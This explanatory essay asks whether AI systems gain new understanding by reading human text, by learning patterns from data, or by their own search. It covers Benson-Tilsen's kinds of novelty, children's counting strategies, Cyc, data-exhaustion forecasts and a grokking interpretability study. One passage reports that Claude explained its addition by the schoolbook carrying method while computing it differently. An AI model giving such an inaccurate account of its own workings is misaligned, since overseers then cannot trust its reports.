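# Will AI systems gain new understanding by creating it or by reading it?

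## What the question asks

An AI system can gain new understanding by reading human writing that already states it, or by building it itself, during training or through its own search. In *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2023) guessed that changes running through a whole system will come mainly from understanding the system builds itself. This guess bears on the risks of advanced AI. According to *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, a mind that keeps growing ends up thinking with ideas and skills that its observers do not share, and their predictions about it fail. People can look up the ideas a system has read, but there may be no description anywhere of the ideas it has made for itself.

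### One sum, two routes

Children can learn the same way of adding by discovering it or by being shown it. To add 3 and 2, a child raises three fingers on one hand and two on the other, then counts all the raised fingers from one. Children usually find this method without instruction. Poletti, Krenger and colleagues (2024), in *Finger counting training enhances addition performance in kindergarteners*, had teachers in France show it to five- and six-year-olds in six ten-minute sessions over two weeks, then tested the children on different sums. Among those who had not used their fingers before, correct answers rose from 37.3% to 77.1%, compared with a rise from 39.6% to 47.8% among similar children without the training. Being shown the method was enough for most of these children, though the researchers had thought it might make sense only to a child who had discovered it.

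In a smaller experiment, children who were taught the method also did better than a comparison group that memorized the answers to the practice sums. Among children who had not counted on their fingers, those who learned the method went from 22.2% to 90.7% on new sums, and those who memorized answers went from 15.9% to 39.4%. Only 31 children were in that comparison, nine of whom learned the method, so the exact figures are only a rough guide. Poletti and colleagues also caution that they taught a procedure, which some children may have learned without understanding any better what a number is.

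Older children use a faster method. They start from the larger number and count on, saying "3" and then "4, 5". *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses* (Jones and VanLehn, 1991) discusses a study in which the psychologists Siegler and Jenkins interviewed eight children every week for eleven weeks. As far as Siegler and Jenkins could tell, the children's schools were teaching only counting all. Seven of the eight began to count on from the larger number anyway, and the videotapes show that the experimenter didn't help them.

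Without such tapes, it is hard to tell whether a child invented counting on or was taught it, because the child looks the same either way. *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition* (Krenger, Bagnoud and Thevenot, 2026) followed 207 Swiss children for three years and established the order in which the methods usually appear. It could not rule out that a teacher or parent had taught some of the children to count on.

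A language model, a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, can hold the results of both routes at once. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, examines the internal workings of the company's model Claude as it added 36 and 59. Two computations ran in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other finding its last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. If so, Claude's explanation came from reading, while the different method it used came from training.

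### Four kinds of novelty

*Structure, creativity, and novelty* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022) uses "element" for anything that combines with other things to make up a mind, such as a concept, a skill, a memory, or a habit of inference. Creativity is the process by which a mind makes elements for itself. A mind can also get elements from other minds, and on this view most learning combines creativity with a large share of copying.

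In the January 2023 essay, Benson-Tilsen uses "novelty" to mean understanding that a mind acquires and makes available for its own use. The essay distinguishes four ways novelty can relate to what the mind already has, and illustrates them by treating first a language and then a computer program as if it were the mind.

| Kind of novelty | Relation to the existing system | In a language | In a program |
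|---|---|---|---|
| Endosystemic | Fits in beside the old elements and connects to them as they connect to each other | A new word | A new function definition |
| Diasystemic | Consists of many shifts across the system that add up to something coherent | A change of grammar | Rewriting object-oriented code in a functional style, so that underlying structure shows |
| Parasystemic | Holds together tightly within a part of its own, and only loosely with the rest | Scientific jargon, or a new dialect | Using a library, and especially modifying one |
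| Ectosystemic | Stays outside, with at most a narrow connection | Meeting a foreign language | Exchanging data with a separate system |

(Object-oriented code bundles data with the operations that act on it. Functional code builds everything out of functions that take inputs and return outputs. To go from one to the other, a programmer has to touch nearly every part of the program.)

A geometric picture makes the contrast between the first two rows more exact. In a space with one axis, *eᵢ*, for each existing element, endosystemic novelty is like a movement along a single axis. Diasystemic novelty is like a movement in a direction *v* for which *v · eᵢ* is positive for many axes, so that a great many coordinates change together, though each may change only a little. Symbolic algebra is one of Benson-Tilsen's examples of diasystemic novelty. Once mathematicians could write *x*² − *x* + 1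 = 0 instead of spelling out the same condition in a long sentence, they did all of their algebra differently.

The four kinds overlap, and Benson-Tilsen says they are not meant as strict categories. The size of a new understanding doesn't show which kind it is. Benson-Tilsen doubts that moving from Newton's physics to quantum mechanics changes a person's whole conceptual scheme, though people often cite it as an example. Most people who learn quantum mechanics keep their everyday and Newtonian physics, each with its own uses, so the new theory is closer to parasystemic. An AI system could likewise master an entire field and be otherwise unchanged.

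Some "diasystemic" understanding can be put into words. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of Bayesian epistemology, the practice of treating beliefs as probabilities and revising them by a fixed rule. Some people first encounter it as a stated idea and then deliberately apply it to the rest of their thinking. So although Benson-Tilsen doubts that reading leads to this kind of understanding, the example shows that it can, at least for humans.

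### The guess, step by step

Benson-Tilsen suggests that humanity's explicit knowledge, meaning the ideas, theories and methods that someone has written down, might already be enough to make an agent extremely powerful without many further discoveries. If the agent could gather, integrate and apply all of this knowledge, it might be able, for instance, to manufacture things with atomic precision. But then something must explain why no such agent exists yet. Benson-Tilsen tentatively identifies the missing thing as diasystemic novelty, a system-wide change, or perhaps a more radical version of it in which a system forms from nothing. Benson-Tilsen guesses that AI systems will more likely get there "by gaining endosystemic novelty through internal creativity, rather than by reading about it".

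That sentence contains two claims. The first is that the system will gain the new understanding through its own creative activity, not from human descriptions of that understanding. The second is that the system will acquire elements that each fit in beside the old ones, and that these will bring about the system-wide change. One claim could hold for a system without the other. For example, a system might read thousands of separate facts and techniques, each written by a person, and reorganize itself as it absorbed them, even though no text had described the reorganization. The essay gives no rule for scoring this case, which may well be the most common.

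Benson-Tilsen describes the essay as "more like research notes than exposition", introduces the guess with "I would guess", and does not argue for it at length. The next paragraph turns to whether making a network bigger counts as novelty. (It doesn't by itself, though it can make some novelty possible.) A companion essay from March 2023 notes that system-wide novelty tends to be hard to make explicit, which is at least a partial reason for the guess.

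That companion essay, Benson-Tilsen (2023), *Explicitness*, also shows why encountering a statement is only part of acquiring what it states. It calls an element explicit *for a mind* to the extent that the mind can apply it to its other elements. The example is a formula from topology in which Benson-Tilsen can define every term without really knowing what the formula means. Whoever worked it out had connected it to many other ideas, and the reader receives it without those connections. In the more ordinary usage, where explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has stated, the formula is explicit but the reader has not yet integrated it. A mind that has integrated an element uses it wherever it is relevant, even where nobody has mentioned it by name.

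### How a language model learns

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, which are numbers stored in the model. A large model has many billions of weights. They start as random values, and an automatic process called training adjusts them.

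The usual method of training is gradient descent. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually follows. A formula turns this into a penalty, the loss:

*L* = −ln *p*

Suppose the text runs "36 + 59 =" and the next token is "95". If the model gave "95" a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. If it gave 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. Calculus then yields, for each weight *w*, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed a little, and the training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

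*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the length of the step. The program repeats this step over an enormous number of passages. No one specifies *how* the model should arrive at 95. Any weights that make the right token more probable will do, so a model can end up using a method that no programmer chose.

Pretraining is this procedure applied to a very large body of text, and the result is a base model. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as examples of helpful answers. This changes the weights again. Context is the text available to a model while it answers, including the user's question and any accompanying documents. A model can use a rule in its context, but this doesn't change its weights. If the text is missing the next time, the model no longer has what it got from that text.

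In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with Benson-Tilsen, the researcher Abram Demski describes what each stage of training can draw on. A model with pretraining alone can at best match what people are able to write in large quantities. Training on human ratings raises that limit to what people can recognize as good, even if they could not have written it. For tasks with checkable answers, such as many math problems, the model can write out long chains of reasoning, and developers train it on the ones that succeed. People still choose the tasks and the checks, but nobody needs to have written the solution.

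### Reading, learning from text as data, and searching

The choice between creating and reading is too coarse for systems that learn in this way. This report separates three routes to new understanding: reading, learning from text as data, and a system's own search. This division is the report's analysis of Benson-Tilsen's question and does not appear in the essay.

Reading means gaining an understanding from a text that states it. For example, a textbook says to add the units, carry the one and then add the tens, and the model comes to add that way, or at least to explain addition that way. Learning from text as data means picking up patterns that texts contain but don't state, as children learn grammar from speech rather than grammar books. Web pages, invoices and homework sheets contain countless correct sums, and a model that has to predict the digits after the equals sign will do better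 if it develops a way to add. Claude probably learned its parallel computations this way. Demski gives a purer case in the debate, in which researchers trained a language model only on inputs and outputs of an unnamed Python function. The model could sometimes write out the function's code, even though the data never stated the rule.

A system's own search means trying things out and keeping what works. An old example, again from addition, is Jones and VanLehn's program GIPS. It could perform sixteen operations, such as raising a finger or starting a count, and they set it up to add by counting all. It recorded the conditions under which each operation succeeded, with a user telling it whether an attempt had worked. At first it stopped raising fingers on the left hand when a running count reached the right number, reset the count for the other hand, and then counted everything again. Over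 many sums, its record showed that the number of raised fingers always matched the count. It began to stop based on the fingers alone, and when this worked, it deleted the condition about the count. It then no longer reset the count between hands, so the count continued to the total and the recount dropped out. Jones and VanLehn also made the program sometimes fail when the larger number came second, to imitate the confusion they supposed children to feel, and it learned to put the larger number first. After one more deletion of the same sort, it counted on from the larger number, the method that seven of the eight children had found.

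GIPS discovered that method itself, but its developers gave it the starting method, all sixteen operations and a verdict on each attempt, so even this small system mixes instruction with discovery. Today's systems mix them far more thoroughly. During reinforcement learning, a language model searches using concepts it learned in pretraining from text that people wrote.

Pretraining mixes reading with learning from data at every step. The same body of text contains the rule for carrying in addition and millions of sums that follow it. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave the next token, so the training procedure doesn't distinguish a statement of the rule from an example of it. Knowing that a model "was trained on human text" is therefore not enough to determine whether it learned arithmetic from textbooks or worked it out from receipts.

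The answer depends largely on whether learning from data counts as creating understanding or reading it, and Benson-Tilsen's own writings are not consistent on this. The 2022 essay lists gradient descent among the processes from which new elements can emerge, which suggests creation. But the same list classes imitating someone's behavior as copying from another mind, and predicting human text resembles imitation. In the debate, Benson-Tilsen distinguishes getting an idea "originarily", by having it originate in one's own mind, from getting it by other means, such as copying. An idea can be originary even if someone else had it first. Benson-Tilsen argues that children form the concept of a chair largely by themselves and attach the word to it afterwards, and that language models do not learn in that way, which suggests copying.

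The answer depends largely on whether learning from data counts as creating or copying. If it counts as creating, the guess is close to true already, because a model's command of grammar is about as system-wide as anything in it and owes little to grammar books. The guess is a much stronger prediction if learning from data counts as copying, since systems would then have to remake themselves through search and reasoning that go beyond the patterns in human writing. Internal creativity in the broad sense, forming a new element without a text that states it, includes both learning from data and this further search and reasoning, so a finding in favor of "creating" means little unless it is clear which one was found.

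### What would count as evidence

The cleanest evidence for reading is a comparison between two copies of a model, only one of which has read a statement of the rule. If only that copy gains the ability, the statement made the difference. The other copy should get worked examples instead, as the comparison children got answers to memorize, because otherwise the gain might come from extra practice with the subject. The copy that read the rule should also be able to use it on tasks that do not mention it, since a model that can only recite the rule has not integrated it.

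Conversely, to test for learning from text as data, researchers withhold every statement of a rule, leave the examples in, and see whether the ability still develops. They can also look inside a trained model for a procedure that nobody has described, as Anthropic did with Claude's addition. This second kind of evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody can be sure that a body of text the size of the internet contains no description of the procedure.

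The best evidence that a system has learned through search comes from settings with no human text, such as when it learns a game by playing against itself. Learning through search is harder to establish in language models, because a skill that appears after reinforcement learning may already have been in the base model, showing up once in a few hundred attempts, and training may only have made it reliable. The useful test is whether the base model ever shows the skill when given a very large number of attempts. A new result in mathematics or science is another kind of evidence, if neither the result nor the idea behind it appeared in anything the model had read.

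None of this yet addresses the words "system-wide", because a new proof is only one new element, however hard it was to find. A diasystemic change should show up as many abilities shifting together, including abilities that nobody was training. On the path that Benson-Tilsen describes, the small self-made elements should come before that shift. Single benchmark scores cannot show this pattern. A model's own account of how it came to understand something is also poor evidence, as Claude's answer about carrying the one shows.

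## The arguments for reading and for creating

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, took both sides of this question in turn. In the 1970s and early 1980s, he wrote programs that looked for new ideas on their own. From 1984, his team typed common knowledge into a machine by hand, hoping that it would one day know enough to learn the rest by reading. Lenat changed his mind because he had watched creative programs get stuck, and his reasons for changing it are one of the oldest arguments for reading.

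### Lenat's change of mind

Lenat's program AM started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding interesting new concepts. Each concept was a short piece of code, and AM made new concepts by altering the code of old ones. It found many, then stopped finding more. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, attributed this to a shortage of heuristics, because AM opened up new fields of mathematics but could not invent heuristics suited to them.

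The next program, Eurisko, therefore treated heuristics as one more subject to explore. At first almost every heuristic it made was useless or worse. Lenat concluded that AM had been lucky in its programming language, Lisp, which is so close to mathematics that a small change to the code for a useful concept often gives another useful concept. But changing the code for a heuristic slightly usually gives nonsense. Lenat designed a new language that spread each heuristic over dozens of labeled slots, and after that small changes usually produced something meaningful. This system-wide change came mainly from Lenat, although Eurisko also looked for new kinds of slot. Eurisko could also rewrite its control procedures, but this always led to bugs.

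Eurisko ran for several thousand hours of computer time. What held it back in the end was ignorance of the ordinary world, according to Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. Edward Feigenbaum had helped to build Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules, and Dendral shows how knowledge can take the place of search. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N there were 42,867,912 structures to consider. Rules of chemistry cut the list to 1,074,648, and rules for interpreting one further kind of measurement cut it to one. Lenat and Feigenbaum's argument runs roughly as follows:

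1. A program needs knowledge to tell a promising new idea from a useless one, so a program that knows little learns slowly.
2. Discovery is therefore a poor way to get started.
3. Once a program understands language, it can take in an idea by reading faster than it could rediscover it.
4. So people should first enter a large base of knowledge by hand, then let the program read, and leave discovery for the ideas that nobody has had yet.

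They drew this as a graph of how fast a program can learn against how much it already knows. Hand-coding is a nearly flat line, and reading starts below it but later overtakes it. Both drop to zero at the frontier of human knowledge, where "there is no one to tell you the next piece of knowledge", and only discovery continues. They forecast that fewer than a million entries would bring a significant improvement, and that this would take about two centuries of human labor and $50 million, spread over a decade. Another decade of reading might then produce a system with the breadth of human knowledge, possibly before 2000.

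The hand-built base was called Cyc. Liu, in *Cyc*, estimates that over forty years it took 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce 30 million rules and no evidence of general intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is more favorable and considers it a ground-breaking experiment that "never fully gelled". The first stage of the plan never led to the second. Language models later did without that first stage, building their starting knowledge from text by machine learning, which Lenat (1995) still listed among the "free-lunch tactics" that Cyc avoided.

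The claim that a learner must know a lot before it can discover much has held up better, since a language model searches only after pretraining. The best counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go from the rules alone. Lenat and Feigenbaum had allowed for something like it when they said that enough raw speed might suffice for a fixed goal such as beating every human at chess. Their argument is strongest where a program has no easy way to tell whether its new idea is good.

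### Knowledge waiting for a reader

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a more dramatic conclusion from the speed of reading. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, models the growth of an AI system with a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at the speed of a program that has already worked through 500 million web pages. Within a few weeks it has mastered the Library of Congress. It then knows far more than any person and thinks much faster, so Bostrom counts it as at least weakly superintelligent. The unread library is a "content overhang". Because the content already exists, recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve) is low, and a modest amount of optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) brings an enormous gain.

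This argument depends on the machine reaching roughly human ability before it has read most of what people have written. Bostrom makes the gain conditional on a system that previously had no access to the material or could not digest it. It is hard to see how a machine would learn to read that well without reading most of what there is. Language models read much of the public internet when they could barely hold a conversation, so they used up a large part of the overhang on the way. A different sort of overhang may remain, in knowledge that a model has taken in but not integrated. That is closer to the gap Benson-Tilsen describes between humanity's explicit knowledge and an agent that could apply all of it.

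Decades earlier, the information scientist Don Swanson had found a small case of unused knowledge. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), Swanson compared two groups of medical papers that did not cite each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood thinner, platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less prone to tighten. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have thick blood, clumping platelets and vessels that tighten too readily. Anyone who read both could infer that fish oil might help with Raynaud's, but no one had published the idea. In 1989 Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues reported a controlled trial in which fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's by itself, but not in those who had it along with another disease.

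If one literature shows that A reduces B, and another shows that B contributes to C, then A may reduce C, even if no text mentions A and C together. The number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of findings. Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out that a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences between pairs of entries, far more than people could check. If Swanson's argument is right, a system that has read everything should be able to produce many new findings without running any experiments.

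But nearly all of the trillion pairs are useless, and picking out fish oil and Raynaud's takes judgment that neither literature supplies. Researchers also needed a trial to find out that the idea works for only some patients. This is a mixed case because both premises come from reading, while the conclusion comes from the reader's own reasoning. The conclusion is endosystemic, since a doctor who learns it knows one more treatment but thinks about medicine in the same way as before.

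### The argument from culture

People are perhaps the best evidence that copying beats inventing. *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, collects stories of European explorers stranded where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior while eating nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha people ate safely. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in ways that reduced the harm, but Burke and Wills copied only part of the method. The Yandruwandha could eat the plant safely without knowing about vitamins, by preparing it as their elders did.

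Henrich argues that people owe most of their abilities to practices built up over many generations, which a single clever person can't replace by thinking hard. Applied to AI, his argument implies that a machine will gain more from inheriting these practices than from anything it invents, and that without them it should be about as helpless as Burke and Wills.

This argument for reading has two problems. First, most of the inherited knowledge was never written down. Children learned to prepare nardoo by watching and joining in, which is closer to learning from text as data than to reading a statement. Second, people had to discover that knowledge in the first place. Someone tried each useful step in the recipe, perhaps by accident, and others kept what worked. Culture is therefore also a slow search carried out by many people. Many AI systems that exchanged their results could in principle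 build their own culture much faster, and then Henrich's account would support creation as well.

### What texts leave out

The case for creating starts with what people know but have not written down. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the example of a cyclist in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who begins to tip over steers toward the falling side. For a given angle of tilt, the curvature *k* of the path depends on the speed *v*:

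*k* ∝ 1/*v*²

To correct a given lean, a cyclist going twice as fast needs to steer along a path with only a quarter of the curvature. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright. Polanyi later summed up the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell".

The Cyc team found the same thing when they tried to write down what everyone knows. They worked through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, and Lenat and Feigenbaum say that the facts in the sentences mattered less than what the author assumed the reader already knew. For instance, if a smelter uses up coke to turn ore into metal, the coke and the ore must be worth less than the metal. No encyclopedia explains this, because the explanation would insult the reader.

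Benson-Tilsen suggests that system-wide changes may tend to go unstated because they are bigger than single ideas and because people are too immersed in them to notice them. The link is only a tendency, since the exact movements you use to unlock your front door are also hard to put into words but affect nothing else you do. If people have stated few of the understandings that run through a whole mind, an AI system can't get the rest by reading and will have to get them some other way.

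"Some other way" could mean learning from patterns in text rather than invention. A model could learn that ore is cheaper than metal from the numbers in price lists, news reports and company accounts, even though encyclopedias don't state it. So the argument from tacit knowledge is strong against reading but much weaker against learning from text as data. If the argument is right, a model should pick up grammar and common sense without anyone stating them, and adding a statement should make little difference. The argument may still count against both routes for skills like balancing on a bicycle, which leave few traces in text of any kind.

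Some people go further and say that a reader has to build an idea even when a text states it clearly. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, observe that nobody really understands physics straight after a lecture, only after exercises and years of reflection. They think that people construct this understanding more than they acquire it. That seems right about physics, but less obviously right about everything, given how quickly most of the French kindergartners took up finger counting. If all reading is partly building, then reading and creating differ in degree, and what matters is how much of the building a text saves the reader.

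### The end of the text

Reading can't go beyond what has been written, so it has to stop at the frontier in Lenat and Feigenbaum's graph. This is close to being true by definition, but it doesn't show how capable a system can become before it reaches the frontier. Swanson's example shows that many discoveries can still be made behind the frontier by combining texts that no one has put together. No person has read more than a small fraction of what is there, so a system could also have broader knowledge than any expert without crossing the frontier.

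A more practical version of the argument concerns quantity. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2022, revised in 2024), estimated how much public human text is good enough to train on. The 2024 figure is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the largest training sets grow by a factor *g* each year from a size *D*, they reach a stock of size *S* after

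*t* = ln(*S*/*D*) / ln *g*

years. Meta trained Llama 3, which it released in April 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues put the growth factor at about 2.4. With *S* at 300 trillion, *t* comes to 3.4 years, which points to the second half of 2027. Their own range for when developers will have used the whole stock is 2026 to 2032. In 2022 they had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, so the date has already moved once, partly because they came to think that filtered web pages and repeated passes over the same text are more useful than they had supposed.

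If text runs short, further gains must come from somewhere else, such as text that models write themselves, or trial and reward. The shortage would first hurt learning that uses text as data, since a model may need millions of sums before it can add reliably. But a model can read a clearly stated idea even if it appears on only one page. A shortage of tokens is therefore weak evidence about how many stated ideas a model has yet to integrate.

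In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go programs, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that AI systems will have to learn mostly from what happens when they act. They give two main reasons. Developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that can make a strong system better. Human data also can't contain the most valuable new results, such as new theorems and technologies, because these lie beyond what people understand. Silver and Sutton predict that experience will become the main source of improvement and will eventually dwarf the human data that systems use today. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical statements. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more.

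They also give a reason to distrust inherited ideas in general. A system that had learned to reason from the writing of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits, and one that had learned from the writing of 300 years ago would explain it by Newton's mechanics. Without contact with the world, neither could find out that it was wrong.

The hundred thousand human proofs weaken the strong form of this argument, since AlphaProof searched with concepts that people had already worked out. Speed is a separate problem. A computer can check a proof in moments, but most real-world tests take longer. Lenat and Feigenbaum remarked that a million people working on a cure for cancer would not find one in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months or years and its result decides which one to run next. Silver and Sutton's prediction should therefore come true soonest in mathematics,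 programming and games, and much later in medicine.

### Doubts about new concepts

All of these arguments assume that an AI system could form a new concept if it had to. Some people doubt this, at least for current models. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, describes having been an excellent student and then a mediocre researcher, unable to invent anything that wasn't already in a book. In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf (2025) argues that language models have the same weakness. In Wolf's view, great discoveries begin when somebody questions what everyone has learned, as Copernicus did, but training rewards a model for agreeing with what people have written. Models therefore fill in the gaps between things people already know, which Wolf calls "manifold filling".

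Wolf predicted that a model would soon find a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' proofs, but said this would not be a breakthrough of Einstein's kind, because someone else had set the question. By the same standard, a brilliant move in Go does not count. Fortune (2025) reports Wolf saying that inventing a game as complex as Go would be the bigger challenge. Wolf also said that models would not produce scientific revolutions until developers found a way to reward them for doubting their training data, and proposed testing a model on a recent discovery that it has not read about.

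Part of Wolf's argument is already out of date. Wolf wrote in March 2025 that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, but by late 2026 AI systems had settled famous open problems in mathematics. The forecast about paradigm shifts has not been disproved, but it is unclear what counts as a paradigm shift. One of Wolf's own examples is the use of CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, to edit genes. Scientists had known of CRISPR's odd repeated sequences since the 1980s, but experiments confirmed the immune function only in 2007, and the gene-editing proposal came five years later. Wolf mistakenly dates knowledge of the immune system to the 1980s, and so describes a 25-year wait for someone to see its wider use. Applying a known mechanism to a new purpose closely resembles Swanson's fish oil finding, so if CRISPR counts as a paradigm shift, a system that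 is good enough at recombining existing knowledge might produce one.

Andy Masley, who writes a blog on AI, makes a more careful version of the complaint. Masley thinks it is absurd to say that AI can't create new knowledge, and as a counterexample asks Claude how many orders of avocado toast would pay for the renovation of Union Station in Washington. The answer is about half a billion, which presumably nobody knew before. Masley is more doubtful about new concepts. He finds it hard to imagine a current model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training data had hinted at them, and so sees a good chance that such models will never fully match human intelligence. Inventing such a concept is hard for people too. Chinese mathematicians calculated with negative numbers about two thousand years ago, but some leading European mathematicians still called them absurd or fictitious in the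 sixteenth century.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik objects to treating language models as minds. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), by Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik, classes them with writing, print and libraries as cultural technologies that pass on what people have found out. A child learns how the world works by poking at it and seeing what happens, which a model that has only absorbed text has never done. On this view, models should be good at passing on known solutions and poor at finding new causes or new uses for things. Henrich's point about the power of culture here becomes a reason to think models add little to it, because their own power comes from it. The view fits a base model well, but it fits less well a system that acts, sees results and learns from them, as Silver and Sutton want systems to do.

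Budd and Scarfe accept that current systems can do impressive things inside tight constraints, but say that the understanding in those constraints comes from outside the system. On its own, a model can often recognize a good solution but produce only mediocre ones. The argument has some merit, but a proof checker is a poor example of outside understanding, because it reports whether a proof is valid without suggesting which idea to try.

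Jeffrey Heninger (2024) states the doubt most precisely in *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*. The span of a set of vectors is everything you can make by scaling and adding them. Heninger treats ideas as vectors and claims that neural networks can reach anything in the span of their inputs but nothing outside it, while people can enlarge the span. Heninger lists six things it would be surprising to see AI do by 2050, such as inventing hyperbolic geometry after learning only to prove theorems in Euclid's geometry, or inventing cubism after seeing only photographs and naturalistic art.

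The weak point is what to count as the original vectors. Heninger grants that chess programs have found strategies that were new to grandmasters, but replies that these are still recombinations of moves, even if not of known strategies. By that reasoning, every possible book is a recombination of letters. Heninger answers that some sets are too big to search. In Nicaragua, a few hundred deaf children with no shared language were brought together at a new school from 1977, and within a decade they had invented a language with its own grammar. Heninger thinks this was far too quick for them to have found it by trying out gestures.

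Even if Heninger is right, the claim does less damage to Benson-Tilsen's guess than it seems to. In Benson-Tilsen's geometric picture, a system-wide change could be as simple as

*v* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *eₙ*

That vector is a sum of existing elements, so it lies inside their span, while Heninger is asking for a direction outside it. A network might therefore fail at everything on Heninger's list and still reorganize itself completely, using only ideas it already had.

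## How training builds structure that no text describes

We can see a system form its own idea most clearly in a network that has never read anything. In 2023, researchers analyzed the inner workings of a small network trained only on sums and their answers, and wrote out the method of addition it had developed.

### How a new element forms

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and changes these vectors layer by layer until they yield a prediction. Neurons make many of these changes. Each takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it and, if the sum is large enough, sends a signal to later layers. Attention heads, the other main component, move information from one place in the text to another.

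The weights start out random, so at first the neurons do nothing useful. Take a neuron with one incoming weight *w* and one outgoing weight *u*, both small and positive. When a positive input *x* arrives, the neuron adds about *u* · *w* · *x* to the model's output. If a larger output would have lowered the loss, gradient descent raises both weights in these proportions:

Δ*w* ∝ *u* · *x* and Δ*u* ∝ *w* · *x*

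Each of the two weights grows faster the larger the other is, so the change is slow at first and then speeds up. A neuron that happened to respond weakly to something useful comes to respond strongly, and later layers start to depend on its signal, though nobody designed it for that role.

Training can also build new elements from old ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks.

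To find an element, researchers usually look at which inputs activate a neuron or group of neurons and guess what it does. Then they switch it off or overwrite its value, and check whether the output changes as they predicted. They need the second step because a network can contain a striking pattern that has no effect on its answers.

### A network that turned numbers into angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained the small network to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

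The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on the other pairs, so it had memorized the answers. Nanda and colleagues kept training it on the same pairs, and after about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

By then the network was treating each number as an angle. For a frequency *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number, it represented *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* in the same way. It then combined them by the school formulas for the sum of two angles:

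cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, it gave each possible answer *c* the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

A clock with seven hours makes this easy to follow. Let *w* = 2π/7, so that each number is worth a seventh of a full turn, or about 51.4 degrees. To add 5 and 4, turn by 257.1 degrees and then by another 205.7. That makes 462.9 degrees (after rounding), which is one full turn and 102.9 degrees more, the angle for 2. Since 5 + 4 = 9 and 9 leaves a remainder of 2, this is correct. The scores are:

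| Possible answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(*w*(5 + 4 − *c*)) | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers, the angles are much closer together, and for any single frequency some wrong answer scores 0.998. The network solved this problem by adding up the scores from five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the answer just above it gets about −2.

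To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, and its accuracy fell to chance. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies instead, it did slightly better than before. They also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, which lowered the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

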